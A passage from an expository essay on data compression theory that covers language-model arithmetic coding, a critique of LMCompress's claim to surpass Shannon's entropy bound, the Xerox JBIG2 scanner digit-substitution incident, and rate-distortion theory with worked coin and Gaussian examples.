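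Their remedy, PMATIC, has both sides round the probabilities so coarsely that small differences disappear. It represents each token as a fixed string of bits and codes these bits one at a time, so each step needs only the probability that the next bit is 1. Suppose the two computers never differ by more than 0.01 and the method divides the range from 0 to 1 into four bins. If the encoder computes 0.482, the decoder's value must also be between 0.25 and 0.5, and both can use the middle of that bin, 0.375. Rounding alone fails near the edge of a bin. If the encoder computes 0.507 and the decoder 0.499, they would round to different values. The encoder therefore sends an extra helper bit before each bit of the token. If the helper bit is 0, the decoder uses the middle of its own bin, and if it is 1, the decoder uses the nearest edge, here 0.5. Adler and Tang prove that the two sides always agree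 as long as the difference stays within the limit and the bins are more than four times as wide as the limit.

In the laptop test, every file decoded correctly with the limit at 0.01, but none did at 0.001. Raising the limit makes the compressed files larger. On a sample of Wikipedia text, plain arithmetic coding with Llama 3.1 reached a compression rate of 7.8%, which rose to 8.5% with a limit of 0.00001, 13.5% with 0.001 and 24.9% with 0.01. At 0.01, helper bits made up about a third of the compressed files on average across all the tests, and much of the remaining increase comes from the coarse rounding. The conventional programs in the same comparison did worse, with xz at 46.5%. But xz uses LZMA2, which reached 23.0% on the full gigabyte of Wikipedia text that Delétang and colleagues used, so the advantage may well disappear on long files at 0.01. Adler and Tang expect to save some space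 with a better code for the helper bits, which are 1 much less often than the current code assumes. PMATIC ran out of time in the speed tests by Adams and colleagues.

The alternative is to remove the differences at their source, by making the processor add terms in the same order regardless of how many positions it handles at once. LLMc uses this approach, which the company Thinking Machines Lab had published shortly before. Yan and colleagues wrote their own version and checked that the encoder and decoder got bit-for-bit identical results, but they tested it on only one type of graphics processor. It may not have helped with two different laptops. Even on that one type of processor, it did not work for every design. In one experiment, a small and a large model took turns decoding, and some files still came out wrong with 16-bit arithmetic. Yan and colleagues could not find the operation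 at which the encoder and decoder first diverged, and switched to 32-bit arithmetic for that experiment. Every file they tried then decoded correctly.

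## LMCompress and the claim to have passed Shannon's bound

LMCompress is a lossless compressor introduced by researchers in China and Canada. Like the text compressors above, it combines arithmetic coding with a large generative model, but it also handles images, video and audio. In *Understanding is Compression* (2024), Li, Huang and colleagues described their results as "shattering the Shannon entropy upper bound in a great scale". They call it an upper bound because they measure performance by the compression ratio, the original size divided by the compressed size, and entropy sets a maximum for that ratio. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025 as *Lossless data compression by large models*.

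### Models, test files and results

For text, LMCompress uses LLaMA3-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter language model, after further training on text from the same field as the text being compressed (medicine or law). For images, it uses iGPT, an OpenAI model that predicts a picture one pixel at a time. It also uses iGPT for video, frame by frame, because the open video models did not output the probabilities required for arithmetic coding. For audio, the journal version uses bGPT, a model with only 0.3 billion parameters that works on bytes.

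The table compares LMCompress with the best conventional program that Li and colleagues tried on each set of files. The times are for encoding only.

| Files | LMCompress | Time | Best conventional program | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical abstracts (MeDAL) | 9.06% | 51 minutes | 25.11% (zpaq) | 4.6 minutes |
| Legal texts (Pile of Law) | 4.90% | 100 minutes | 15.94% (zpaq) | 5.9 minutes |
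| Photographs (CLIC2019) | 14.62% | 12.9 hours | 31.16% (JPEG-XL) | 96 seconds |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 17.7% | 21 hours | 39.03% (JPEG-XL) | 85 seconds |
| Video, static scenes | 13.05% | 30.9 hours | 21.05% (H.265) | 16 seconds |
| Video, moving scenes | 19.61% | 36.0 hours | 28.49% (H.265) | 14 seconds |
| Speech (LJSpeech) | 18.26% | 4.6 minutes | 25.42% (OptimFROG) | 8.9 minutes |
| Speech (VoxPopuli) | 20.81% | 4.6 minutes | 27.19% (OptimFROG) | 9.0 minutes |

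These are large improvements, though some of the margins depend on the set-up. When Li and colleagues merged all the related medical text into one file before compressing it, zpaq reached 18.94% because it had more text to learn from. JPEG-XL's rate also fell between the preprint and the journal version, from 52.6% to 39.03% on the ImageNet photographs and from 34.1% to 31.16% on the CLIC photographs. The preprint had taken the 34.1% figure from another paper.

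The extra training on medical text also helped less than it first seemed to. In the preprint, it raised the compression ratio by 8.5%. In the journal version, LLaMA3-8B compresses the abstracts to 9.08% without it and 9.06% with it. On legal texts, the extra training still helps, reducing the rate from 5.86% to 4.90%. Li and colleagues argue that a model that understands its data better also compresses it better. The legal result fits this claim, but the medical result hardly supports it.

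To let LLaMA3-8B read audio, the preprint's method converted each byte into a text character, which dropped one bit in eight, and stored the dropped bits separately. Li and colleagues do not state whether the reported compressed sizes include those bits. The reported sizes were only about 16% of the original, and the dropped bits amount to 12.5% of it before any compression. The journal version needs no such conversion because bGPT works on bytes directly.

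### Exact pixel values

A similar question about the image results is still open. Chen, Radford and colleagues, in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, built iGPT to work with a palette of 512 colours, which they found by grouping similar pixel colours. An ordinary pixel has red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, which allow about 16.8 million colours, so replacing each pixel with the nearest palette colour is lossy. Before the model predicts anything, this replacement cuts each pixel from 24 bits to the 9 needed to number a palette colour. That is 37.5% of the original size, which is better than JPEG-XL's rate on ImageNet.

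Li and colleagues compress the red, green and blue values separately, in runs of 1,024. Neither the preprint nor the supplement to the journal article explains how a value from 0 to 255 becomes one of iGPT's 512 tokens. Giving each value its own token would be lossless, but those tokens would no longer stand for the colours iGPT had learned, so its predictions would probably be poor without retraining. The encoder could instead use the nearest palette colour and store a correction for each pixel, but the corrections would take up space too. iGPT also learned from thumbnails 32 to 64 pixels wide, where the pixel directly above is at most 64 positions back in the sequence. In a full-size photograph, 1,024 values may cover only a row or two, which makes such good predictions even more surprising.

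The supplement also contains a result without this problem. Li and colleagues replaced iGPT with a version of bGPT trained on the raw bytes of images, which can represent every pixel value. It compressed the ImageNet photographs to 34.01% and the CLIC photographs to 28.57%, in about 20 minutes each. Its files are 13% and 8% smaller than JPEG-XL's, whereas iGPT's are 55% and 53% smaller. *OmniZip* (2026), a compressor for several types of data, likewise gives each of the 256 possible byte values its own token. Until someone documents how the iGPT version works, the bGPT figures are safer to use for images. The same doubt applies to the video results, which also depend on iGPT.

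The preprint describes a separate video method and presents it as lossy. A conventional neural codec sends a rough version of the video, and a diffusion model, a type of image generator, fills in detail. The method reached a compression ratio of 582, but Shannon's bound for lossless codes does not apply to it.

### The case for a Kolmogorov paradigm

Li and colleagues base their claim on a different theory of information. They argue that older compressors belong to a "Shannon paradigm" because these rely on frequencies and other computable properties of data, and that large models belong to a "Kolmogorov paradigm", in which the aim is to find the shortest description of the data by any means.

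Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed this theory independently in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a file x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, because a program in one language can include a translator for another. The definition uses no source or probabilities, so it applies to a single file.

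In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) use a file of zeros to show where Shannon's theory seems to fall short. Suppose a source produces a million fair coin flips, and all come out as 0. Shannon's code, which is the best on average for this source, takes a million bits for every file, including this one. But a program can print a million zeros using about 30 bits for the number and a fixed amount for the instruction to repeat.

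Often nobody knows the probabilities, and they may not even exist. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) quotes Kolmogorov's view that probabilities suit a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but that it is unclear how to apply them to the information in a novel. A novel is written once, and it is hard to say which set of possible novels it was drawn from. A theory of individual files has an advantage for data like this.

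No program can compute K(x) for every file x. One can run all possible programs in parallel and keep the shortest that has printed x so far, but a shorter one may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will finish.

Solomonoff's contribution was to turn the same idea into a method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction. It gives a sequence x the weight

m(x) = Σ 2^(−length of P),

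where the sum runs over all programs P whose output begins with x. A program that is 20 bits longer than another gets about a millionth of its weight. To predict the next symbol, one compares m for each possible continuation with m for the sequence so far. After a long run of 010101, most of the weight belongs to short programs that keep alternating, so the method confidently predicts another 0.

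Solomonoff induction can be used without knowing the source. If a program can compute the source's probabilities, the method's predictions converge to them as the sequence gets longer. Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable, but Li and colleagues argue that large models approximate it by training on enormous amounts of data. On this view, LMCompress can exploit any regularity that a program can express, while a conventional compressor finds only the kinds its designers thought of.

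### Testing the claim

The argument is a good reason to expect large models to compress well, but not to expect them to pass the bound. Li and colleagues themselves cite results that a fully trained model's predictions converge to the true probabilities of the source. Arithmetic coding with those probabilities gives an average length of at least the entropy, H, and less than H + 2 bits. So as the model improves, the average length falls toward the entropy but not below it.

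The first version of the LMCompress preprint refers to shattering Shannon's bound, but the next paragraph explains that arithmetic coding with a language model has a "universal upper bound on compression ratios" and that the shortest expected code equals the entropy. The journal article's supplement, which does not contain the phrase about shattering, puts the shortest possible length at the entropy, H, plus two bits. Strictly, rounding adds at most two bits, so the best average length lies between H and H + 2.

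LMCompress beat older compressors with cruder models, not Shannon's bound. As the first section showed, a compressor's average output is the entropy plus the KL divergence between the source and the compressor's model. For the medical abstracts, zpaq's rate works out at 2.01 bits per byte and LMCompress's at 0.72. The entropy is the same for both, so on average the 1.29-bit difference is the difference between their KL divergences. This difference sets no lower limit on the entropy, which nobody knows.

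Conventional programs can use far more bits than a text's entropy requires. In Tacconelli's tests on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, gzip and xz needed close to 2.49 bits per byte, the figure obtained by predicting each byte from only the two before it. CMIX, a much slower program that combines more than 2,000 small models, needed 1.63. A compressor can therefore beat gzip by a wide margin and still be well above the true entropy.

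The contrast Li and colleagues also draw between computable and uncomputable functions does not distinguish LMCompress from zpaq. LMCompress's encoder and decoder both have to run its neural network, so the network's probabilities are computable, like those of any other compressor. An uncomputable ideal may explain why the network works, but a decoder cannot compute it.

Nor would switching to Kolmogorov complexity lower the average. A theorem in the standard textbook by Ming Li, one of the senior authors of the LMCompress work, and Paul Vitányi states that for any source whose probabilities P a program can compute,

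0 ≤ Σ P(x)K(x) − H ≤ K(P) + c.

Here K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities, and c depends only on the programming language. The average length of the shortest programs is therefore at least the entropy, and it exceeds the entropy by at most a constant that depends on the source.

The left-hand inequality follows from the proof in the first section. The definition of K(x) requires programs to mark their own end, so no program is the beginning of another. The shortest programs for all possible files therefore form a prefix code, and no prefix code has an average length below H. The right-hand inequality holds because any x has a program with three parts: a description of the source, a fixed routine that builds Shannon's code from it, and the codeword for x. The codeword takes about log₂(1/P(x)) bits, which averages to H, and the other two parts take at most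 K(P) + c.

For a long series of tosses of a biased coin, the excess is small. Specifying the bias and the number of tosses n is enough to describe the source, and this takes only on the order of log₂ n bits, while the entropy grows in proportion to n. The two measures therefore become practically equal per toss.

When the two are far apart, entropy is the lower one. Suppose a source always produces the same patternless file of a billion bits. The source's entropy is zero, like that of the machine that calculates π, but the file's Kolmogorov complexity is about a billion bits, because the program has to contain the file. The gap arises because Kolmogorov complexity includes the description of the source, which entropy leaves out.

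The million zeros are consistent with this too. By the counting argument in the first section, a fair coin almost never produces a file with a much shorter description. If files of zeros kept turning up, the source would probably not be a fair coin, and its entropy would be lower than a fair coin's. Kolmogorov's objection about novels is harder to answer, but it doesn't support the claim either, because if a novel has no source, it has no entropy for a compressor to compress below.

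Researchers also disagree on whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, tested 26 model versions with 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters on digit sequences from a known class of programs. They compared each model with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a simple method that predicts each symbol from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture of predictors that gives this code a weight of 10% needs at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits more than the code, however long the sequence. Solomonoff's mixture gives every computable predictor some weight, so it also needs at most a fixed number of bits more than the code.

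None of the models stayed within 3.32 bits of the simple code. After 24 symbols, the best was 4.5 bits behind it, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 symbols, the three closest levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture that gave the code a smaller weight would, while others kept falling further behind. Digit sequences are unlike the text these models mostly learned from, so the test provides little evidence about how well they compress medical abstracts. But the results make it hard to treat the models as stand-ins for a universal predictor.

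### Side information and conditional entropy

Still, a compressor can legitimately produce files far smaller than H if the receiver already knows something relevant. Let X be the file and Y the side information. If the receiver knows that Y has the value y, the probabilities that matter are p(x|y), the chances of each file given y. Sender and receiver can agree on a separate code for each y, and the proof of Shannon's bound applies to each of these codes. Averaging over y gives a new bound on the average length:

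L ≥ H(X|Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂(1/p(x|y)).

This is the conditional entropy from the first section, where Y was an imperfect copy of the file. It equals H(X) minus the mutual information between X and Y, so the bound is lower when Y contains more information about the file.

Side information never raises the bound on average, though a particular value of Y can make the receiver less certain. In an example adapted from Grünwald and Vitányi, Y is a warning light that is on 1% of the time. When it is off, X is always 1, and when it is on, X is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the receiver can't see the light, X has an entropy of about 0.045 bits. If the receiver sees that the light is on, the entropy rises to 1 bit, but this happens so rarely that the conditional entropy is only 0.01 bits on average.

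An extreme case is a decoder that holds a library of a million files, each of a million bytes. To send one file, the encoder transmits its catalogue number, which fits in 20 bits because 2^20 is 1,048,576. The decoder looks up the number and returns all 8 million bits exactly, a compression ratio of 400,000. For comparison, LMCompress's best text result corresponds to a ratio of about 20.

This is lossless, and it does not pass the bound. If the sender is equally likely to send any of the files, the conditional entropy given the library is log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.93 bits, just under the 20 bits sent. If one file is sent half the time and the others are equally likely, the entropy falls to about 11 bits, and a code with a very short codeword for that file could get close to it. No lossless code can average fewer bits than the entropy without more side information.

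The other 8 trillion bits are in the library, which someone had to deliver beforehand. The library doesn't help with a file that resembles nothing in it. The encoder would have to send one of the 48,576 spare numbers as a signal and then the file itself, compressed in some other way. A file that differs from a library copy in one byte takes far fewer bits, about 48 plus a marker: 20 for the catalogue number, 20 for the position of the change and 8 for the new byte. If the encoder sends only the catalogue number for that file, the decoder returns the library's version, and the compression becomes lossy.

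The decoder in this example has no model of what the files contain, so a high compression ratio alone is not evidence of understanding.

A trained model is a less extreme form of side information because it stores general patterns, and perhaps some passages, instead of a complete set of files. Scheibner and colleagues similarly distinguish compressors that start untrained and learn from the file itself from language models, which are trained in advance. They consider the second kind more relevant to what people usually mean by the entropy of English, since human readers also know the language before they open a book.

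For a receiver who has LLaMA3-8B, the relevant limit is the entropy of the medical abstracts given that model, which may be much lower than the limit for a receiver with no model. Li and colleagues come close to making this point when they suggest that a sender could openly broadcast compressed messages that only receivers with an equal model could read, as a first layer of encryption.

### Overlap between training and test data

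If the test files were in the training data, the model partly stores those files. The reported rate would still be correct for them, but too low as a prediction for new files.

Chen and colleagues trained iGPT on ImageNet, and Li and colleagues tested LMCompress on ImageNet images without saying whether they came from the part used for training, so iGPT may have memorised some of the test images. However, iGPT was trained on thumbnails, which lack the fine detail of the full-size photographs. The CLIC photographs, which come from a different collection, also provide a rough check. LMCompress's files are 53% smaller than JPEG-XL's on CLIC and 55% smaller on ImageNet. If memorised images had played a large part, the difference between these figures would probably be bigger.

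For text, Li and colleagues used separate parts of each collection for extra training and testing. The test parts could still overlap with LLaMA3-8B's original training data, because both collections consist of documents that were public before Meta released the model. Neither the preprint nor the supplement reports a check for this overlap.

If the model had memorised a fraction f of the abstracts perfectly, so that they took up almost no space, and those abstracts were otherwise no easier or harder to compress than the rest, its rate on new abstracts would be 9.06% divided by 1 − f. That gives 11.3% if f were a fifth and 18.1% if it were half. The model would need to have memorised 64% of the text to lose its advantage over zpaq's 25.11%, or 52% to lose its advantage over the 18.94% that zpaq reached on the merged file. Memorisation on that scale seems unlikely for a model with 8 billion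 parameters trained on a vast range of other text, but a smaller amount could easily have improved the result. Abstracts written after the model's training ended would give a cleaner test.

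## Xerox scanners that changed digits, and rate-distortion theory

In 2013, it emerged that Xerox office scanners had been replacing small pieces of printed pages with similar-looking pieces from elsewhere on the same page. Some of the scanned documents contained wrong numbers that looked sharp and legible. The writer Ted Chiang later opened an essay about ChatGPT with this incident. The scanners' errors show why a lossy compressor needs a definition of error, which is the starting point of Shannon's rate-distortion theory.

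### The altered floor plan

In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, the computer scientist David Kriesel describes how the problem was discovered. On 24 July 2013, he scanned a construction plan on a Xerox WorkCentre and printed the scan. Each room on the plan had a small box showing its area. On the printout, one box showed about 22 square metres, while the box in a much larger room next door showed 14.

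Kriesel then scanned the plan repeatedly on two machines. TechCentral.ie's *Xerox scanners found to sometimes alter numbers* (2013) gives the results for three rooms.

| Scan | Areas in square metres |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 |
| WorkCentre 7535 | 14.13 in all three rooms |
| WorkCentre 7556, one scan | 14.13 in all three rooms |
| WorkCentre 7556, another scan | 17.42 twice, 21.11 once |
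| WorkCentre 7556, a third scan | 14.13 twice, 17.42 once |

Every room area shown in the scans also appears in the original plan, but often in a different room. Kriesel had switched off optical character recognition, which converts pictures of text into characters, so it did not cause the errors. The numbers were correct when he scanned the plan as a TIFF file, which kept every pixel.

A table of costs scanned weeks earlier had an 85 where the original had 65. Someone noticed only because the numbers in such tables normally run in ascending order. Kriesel then printed a page of numbers in 7-point Arial and scanned it, and many of the sixes became eights while their neighbours stayed correct. The false eights had a dent on the left side, which a 6 lacks, so the machine must have copied them from real eights elsewhere on the page.

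### One picture for several symbols

The affected files used JBIG2, a standard for images in which every pixel is black or white. Its specification, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Lossy/lossless coding of bi-level images* (2019), allows both lossless and lossy compression.

JBIG2 can save space on a page of text by reusing pictures of repeated characters. The encoder cuts the page into patches called symbols, which are usually single characters, and groups the ones that look alike. It stores one picture per group in a dictionary. For each symbol on the page, it records a position and the number of a dictionary picture, and the decoder pastes the pictures back into place. At 200 dots per inch, a digit in 7-point Arial is roughly 14 pixels tall and 10 wide, which takes 140 bits uncompressed at one bit per pixel. Choosing one of 128 dictionary pictures takes 7 bits.

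This method, called pattern matching and substitution, is lossy because the decoder prints the same picture for every symbol in a group. Normally the only loss is a little variation in the edges of the letters. But if the encoder puts a 6 in a group represented by an 8, the decoder prints a clean 8. Ye and Cosman (2001), in *Dictionary Design for Text Image Compression with JBIG2*, call this a substitution error. To limit these errors, their encoder matches two symbols only if the percentage of pixels that differ between them is below a low threshold.

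The choice of limit is awkward for small digits. Here are a 6 and an 8 drawn on a grid of 5 by 7 pixels:

```
  6         8
.###.     .###.
#....     #...#
#....     #...#
####.     .###.
#...#     #...#
#...#     #...#
.###.     .###.
```

The 6 and the 8 differ in 3 of 35 pixels, or 8.6%. Two printed copies of the same 6 could easily differ by as much because of uneven ink or a slight shift of the paper. A limit strict enough to separate every 6 from every 8 would therefore also separate some 6s from each other, which would add pictures to the dictionary and make the file larger.

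JBIG2's lossless alternative, soft pattern matching, avoids the problem by using the dictionary picture only as a guess at the actual symbol. The file also stores the differences between the two, so the decoder can restore every pixel. A bad match makes the file longer, as a bad prediction does in arithmetic coding, but doesn't change the page. Kriesel concluded that Xerox had apparently left out this correction. He did not blame JBIG2 itself, which defines how to decode a file but leaves the matching to the encoder.

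A badly compressed photograph often looks blurred or blocky, so the viewer can see that something is wrong. When pattern matching substitutes the wrong digit, the viewer sees no such sign, because the result is a clear picture of a real digit. No one can repair the scan from the file alone, because the file does not record what the replaced symbol looked like.

### Xerox's response

Kriesel told Xerox about the substitutions on 25 July. The support staff he reached did not know they could happen, although some reproduced the problem. He published his findings a week later, and people around the world wrote to him that their machines had the same problem.

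On 6 August, Xerox vice president Rick Dastin and his colleague Francis Tse told Kriesel that the company knew about substitutions. Kriesel's *Conference call with Xerox* explains that the smallest of three file-size settings deliberately gave up data integrity. Xerox had named this setting "normal", which Kriesel criticised. The manual and the machine's web interface warned that the setting could substitute characters. In *Update on Scanning Issue*, Dastin defended it as useful for storing large numbers of low-quality images or sending them over slow connections. He expected most customers to use the factory default, "higher", or the best setting, "highest", for important numbers.

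Xerox then assured customers that they would not see substitutions at the factory defaults. When a user reported on 8 August that even the best setting altered characters, the company replied that it was confident this was a different problem. The next day, Kriesel got wrong numbers at "higher" and 300 dots per inch, a finer resolution than the default required. Kriesel reported in *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545* that a WorkCentre 7545 produced files of 21, 34 and 67 kilobytes at the three settings, all with wrong numbers.

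Xerox then acknowledged a software bug that had been in the machines for eight years and allowed substitutions at every setting. The company released the first patches on 22 August. Kriesel had tested one beforehand and found that it removed pattern matching completely. He estimated that the bug affected hundreds of thousands of machines. Xerox had no central list of its customers, so nobody knew how many machines received the patch.

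How often the errors occurred is also unclear. In a question-and-answer sheet, Xerox (2013) attributed them to "stress documents", which had small, hard-to-read type, contained stray pixels, or had been scanned several times. It said the errors were unlikely in normal office documents. Kriesel objected that small characters could change even when they were perfectly readable on the original. Neither side published a count from a representative set of office documents, and customers could have missed many errors because the scans looked correct.

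### Bans on symbol matching

The errors matter most when the scan replaces the paper. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes a guideline for organisations that destroy originals after scanning them. According to the PDF Association's *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally significant content*, a rule that took effect in March 2015 prohibited two JBIG2 methods, "pattern matching and substitution" and "soft pattern matching". The rule was mandatory for German federal agencies, and a Swiss archiving body had recently adopted a similar one.

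A later version of the guideline (BSI, 2017) still accepts lossy compression in general but bans "symbol coding", the family that includes both methods. The stated reasons are that a faulty encoder may change a document's meaning by swapping characters, and that even with a correct encoder, nobody can establish with enough certainty that the scan matches the original.

The ban covers soft pattern matching even though it can be lossless. An organisation could verify a lossless file by decoding it and comparing every pixel with the uncompressed scan. But a court that receives the file years later, without the paper original or the uncompressed scan, can't repeat that comparison. The stricter rule is therefore understandable.

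Lossy JBIG2 is still available elsewhere. *Installing the JBIG2 encoder*, part of the documentation for OCRmyPDF, a program that processes scanned PDFs, describes lossy JBIG2 as potentially dangerous. It advises against using the method for archives or where numbers matter, and mentions swaps between 6 and 8. It also notes that no other method for black-and-white images compresses more, which explains why anyone would still want lossy JBIG2.

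### Distortion

A designer who accepts some loss has to decide how to measure it. A distortion measure assigns a nonnegative number d(x, x̂) to each pair of an original x and a reconstruction x̂, and a higher number means a worse reconstruction. For a long file, the distortion is usually the average of the distortions of its symbols, such as pixels or letters.

An A4 page at 200 dots per inch has about 3.9 million pixels. If a 6 becomes an 8 and 15 pixels change, the distortion, measured as the share of wrong pixels, is about four in a million. If the measure counts wrong digits instead, that digit has a distortion of 1, the maximum. A ragged but readable 6 could differ from the original in 40 pixels and still have zero distortion by this second measure.

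Both measures are legitimate. A system that minimises wrong pixels will sometimes substitute an 8 for a 6, and the 8 may even have fewer wrong pixels than a ragged 6 would. Rate-distortion theory applies to whichever measure the designer chooses, and gives the minimum number of bits needed to keep the average distortion below a given level.

### Mutual information and the rate-distortion function

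The calculation needs a measure of how much a reconstruction reveals about the original. Let X be the original and X̂ the reconstruction. Their mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about X that comes from seeing X̂:

I(X;X̂) = H(X) − H(X|X̂) = Σ p(x, x̂) log₂[p(x, x̂)/(p(x)p(x̂))].

The sum over all pairs of values is the KL divergence between the pair's actual probabilities and the probabilities the pair would have if X and X̂ were independent, so it is never negative. If X̂ is an exact copy of X, the mutual information equals the entropy of X. If X is a fair coin flip and one flip in a hundred, at random, arrives wrong, the mutual information is 1 − 0.081 = 0.919 bits per flip. Shannon's observer would have to send the missing 0.081 bits per flip as corrections.

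The rate-distortion function is

R(D) = min I(X;X̂), subject to an average distortion of at most D.

The minimum is over all conditional probabilities p(x̂|x), which are rules for turning originals into reconstructions, including random rules. Some rules waste information. For example, one might preserve the position of every stray speck in a scan but get a digit wrong. The rule that achieves the minimum preserves the least information about the original while keeping the distortion within the limit.

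Shannon sketched the theory in his 1948 paper and gave a fuller treatment in 1959. Under his theorem, a compressor needs at least R(D) bits per symbol to keep the average distortion at or below D, and it can get as close to this rate as desired by coding long enough blocks. The simplest version, outlined below, assumes that the source symbols are drawn independently from the same distribution and that the distortion of a single symbol has a maximum.

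Shannon's bound for lossless compression is the zero-distortion end of this curve. Suppose the source has finitely many symbols and only an exact copy has zero distortion. An average distortion of zero then requires X̂ to equal X with probability 1. Knowing X̂ therefore leaves no uncertainty about X, so I(X;X̂) = H(X) and R(0) = H. Allowing some distortion usually lowers the required rate, but the reconstruction is then sometimes inexact.

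The condition about exact copies matters for the scanner because a distortion measure that counts only wrong digits assigns zero distortion between any two readable pictures of a 6. R(0) is then the entropy of the digits, which can be much lower than the entropy of their pixels. A compressor can therefore discard the ragged edges of every character and still get every digit right, but it can't restore the original pixels.

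### Why the rate is achievable

Shannon chose a code at random to prove that the rate is achievable. The rule p(x̂|x) that gives the minimum produces each reconstruction symbol with a certain frequency. To code each block of n symbols in b bits, the code uses a list of 2^b reconstruction sequences of length n, whose symbols are drawn at random with those frequencies. The encoder and decoder both receive this list, called the codebook, before any file arrives. JBIG2's dictionary plays much the same role, but JBIG2 builds it from the page and has to include it in the file.

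For each block of source symbols, the encoder looks for a codebook entry that matches it in the proportions the rule prescribes. For coin flips with 11% errors allowed, the entry should disagree with the block in about 11% of places. The encoder sends the entry's number, which takes b bits, and the decoder uses it to look up the entry.

The remaining question is how large the codebook must be. About 2^(nH(X̂)) sequences have the right frequencies, and about 2^(nH(X̂|X)) of them match a particular source block. A random entry therefore matches with a probability of about 2^(−nI), where I is the mutual information under the chosen rule. With 2^b entries, the chance that none matches is at most about

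e^(−2^(b − nI)).

If b exceeds nI by any fixed amount per symbol, this chance approaches zero as the blocks get longer. The rare failures then contribute almost nothing to the average distortion. Random codebooks work well on average, so at least one must work at least that well.

The proof does not lead directly to a usable compressor. For 1,000 coin flips at half a bit each, the codebook would have 2^500 entries, far too many to store or search. Practical codes structure the codebook so the encoder can find a good entry without searching all of it.

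### Why no compressor can beat it

Now suppose that some compressor describes n source symbols in b bits and keeps the average distortion at or below D. Write Xⁿ for the original sequence, X̂ⁿ for the reconstruction, and D₁ to Dₙ for the average distortion at each position. Then

b ≥ I(Xⁿ;X̂ⁿ) ≥ Σ I(Xᵢ;X̂ᵢ) ≥ Σ R(Dᵢ) ≥ nR(D).

The first step uses the data-processing inequality, which states that processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about something else. The decoder receives at most b bits of information about the original, so its output can't contain more than that. As with lossless codes, adding a generative model or random numbers to the decoder doesn't change this limit, as long as neither depends on the particular file.

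The second step uses the fact that the source symbols are independent, so the uncertainty about the whole original is the sum of the uncertainties about its symbols. After decoding, the remaining uncertainty about the whole is at most the sum of what remains for each symbol. Subtracting the remaining uncertainty from the original uncertainty gives the inequality. The third step applies the definition of R(D) at each position.

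The last step uses convexity, meaning that a straight line between two points on the curve R(D) never falls below the curve. If a coin toss chooses between the best rule for one distortion and the best rule for another, the resulting distortion is the average of the two. Someone who saw both the toss and the reconstruction would have the average of the two amounts of information, and someone who saw only the reconstruction can't have more. The minimum information at the average distortion is therefore no higher than the average of the two minimums. This means that spreading distortion unevenly over the symbols can't save bits overall, and since R(D) never rises as D increases, the total is at least nR(D).

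### A fair coin

Let the source be a fair coin, and let the distortion be the share of flips that the decoder gets wrong. With two possible outcomes, Fano's inequality reduces to H(X|X̂) ≤ h(P), the entropy of a yes-or-no event with the error probability P. If at most a share D of the flips may be wrong, the mutual information is at least 1 − h(D). A reconstruction that is itself a fair coin and disagrees with the original at random in a share D of places has exactly this much. So

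R(D) = 1 − h(D), for D up to 1/2.

Beyond 1/2 the rate is zero, because guessing already gets half the flips right.

The obvious way to use half a bit per flip is to store every second flip and guess the others. Half of the guesses are wrong, so 25% of all flips are wrong. But h(0.11) is almost exactly 0.5, so by the theorem an error rate of about 11% is possible with the same number of bits.

| Bits per flip | Errors when storing some flips and guessing the rest | Lowest possible error rate |
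| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 0.571 | 21.4% | 8.8% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 11% |
| 0.333 | 33.3% | 17.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

A very small code achieves part of this improvement. The encoder takes the flips three at a time and sends one bit for the majority, and the decoder prints either 000 or 111. Two of the eight possible triples come out exactly right and the other six have one error, so the average is 0.75 errors per triple, or 25%. This matches the error rate of storing every second flip but uses a third of a bit per flip instead of half.

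The American mathematician Richard Hamming devised a code that works on blocks of seven flips. It has 16 strings of seven bits, chosen so that each of the 128 possible strings either is one of the 16 or differs from exactly one of them in a single place. The encoder sends the number of the closest of the 16, which takes four bits. One block in eight comes out exactly right and the rest have a single error, so the error rate is 12.5%. Storing four flips out of seven and guessing the other three gives an error rate of 21.4%.

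In the earlier example of 1,000 random bits sent in 900, storing 900 bits and guessing the other 100 was the best method for exact recovery, but it leaves about 50 errors on average. For long blocks, the theorem allows about 13 errors per 1,000 bits, so a compressor that gives up on exact recovery can make far fewer errors.

With the better codes, however, errors can fall anywhere in a block and nothing marks them. If the encoder stores every second flip instead, the guessed flips are in known positions, so the decoder could leave them blank. If unmarked errors are unacceptable, the distortion measure should reflect that, for example by giving a blank a distortion of 1 and a wrong flip infinite distortion. Each blank leaves one bit of uncertainty and every other flip leaves none, so R(D) = 1 − D. At half a bit per flip, no code can then do better than storing half the flips and leaving the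 others blank.

### A Gaussian source

Pixel brightness and sound levels take many values, and a small error is usually better than a large one. The standard measure of error for such data is the squared difference between the original value x and the reconstructed value x̂, (x − x̂)². A Gaussian source is the standard example. Its values are independent and follow a bell curve with variance σ², the average squared distance from the mean.

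For continuous values, an integral replaces the sum in the formula for entropy. On this definition, a Gaussian variable with variance v has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πev), the highest of any variable with that variance. The original therefore has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πeσ²). Given the reconstruction, only the error remains uncertain. Its average square is at most D, so the remaining entropy is at most ½ log₂(2πeD). Subtracting gives a minimum for the mutual information, and a Gaussian error that is independent of the reconstruction attains it:

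R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D), for D up to σ².

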